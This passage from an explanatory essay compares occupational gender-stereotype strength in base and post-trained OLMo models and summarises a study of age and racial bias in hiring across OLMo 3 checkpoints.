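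But a ranking can stay the same while the associations behind it become stronger or weaker. In a rough comparison based on the scores Thaler and colleagues published for OLMo 7B, the odds of a woman were about 11 times as high in cleaning jobs as in repair jobs in the base model, and about 10 times as high in both tuned versions. Between cleaning and computing, the ratio fell from 8 in the base model to 3 after instruction tuning and about 2 after preference training. Post-training seems to have weakened the stereotype about computing while leaving the one about repair work almost unchanged. The claim that only the expression changed is therefore too strong, at least for this model.

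The distinction between what a model writes and what it associates internally matters more in some uses than in others. Readers of a story see only the text, so a model that writes about more female programmers changes what they read, even if its internal associations stay the same. When a model sorts job applications, those associations can affect applicants without appearing in its text.

Evidence on hiring is limited and mixed. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared a base OLMo 3 model with later checkpoints from the OLMo 3.1 series. Age bias worsened significantly during instruction tuning and hardly changed afterwards. The base model slightly favored Black applicants, but this advantage disappeared during instruction tuning. The paper cautions against drawing strong conclusions from a single model.
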